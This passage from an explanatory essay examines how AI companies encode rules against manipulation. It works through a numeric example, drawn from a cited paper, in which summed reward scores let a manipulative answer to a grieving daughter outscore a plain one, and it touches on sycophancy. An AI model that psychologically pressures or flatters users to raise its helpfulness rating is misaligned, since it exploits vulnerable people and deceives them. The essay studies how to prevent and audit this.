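AI companies also set rules for how their own models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Such rules can forbid psychological pressure regardless of whether it causes significant harm or the user has a disability. They can also apply in every country where the company operates.

The force of a rule against manipulation depends partly on how the company builds it into the model. Zhou, Chen and He argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) that developers often combine many aims into one score, so a gain on one aim can make up for a loss on another. Suppose a plain answer to the daughter scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for manipulation. An answer with the window picture scores 9 for helpfulness, because people rate moving answers highly, and 2 for manipulation. If the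 system subtracts the manipulation score from the helpfulness score, the manipulative answer wins by 7 to 6. If avoiding manipulation is a constraint, the system rejects that answer before comparing the others.

Zhou and colleagues want some aims to work like this wherever they apply, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for violating them. They also treat asking a question, admitting uncertainty and declining to answer as separate options for when no acceptable answer is available. The best reply to the daughter might be to ask what her promise covered.

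A constraint against manipulation would rule out psychological targeting but still allow arguments that draw on her faith and the facts of her situation. It wouldn't necessarily prevent sycophancy, since a model can tell her what she wants to hear without exploiting any weakness. Preventing that would require a separate constraint about honesty, as well as one that protects people outside the conversation, such as her father. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that words like "manipulative" have no fixed boundary. A model has to apply them case by case, and the people who rate its answers may disagree about whether reminding her of a promise is a reason or a reproach.

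For that reason, a written rule is only a statement of intent until somebody tests the model against it. The paired-profile audit doesn't require access to the company's code or training data. Some chatbots let users describe themselves in the settings, so a consumer group could enter a description of the calm daughter, then one of the anxious daughter, and count the answers each receives.
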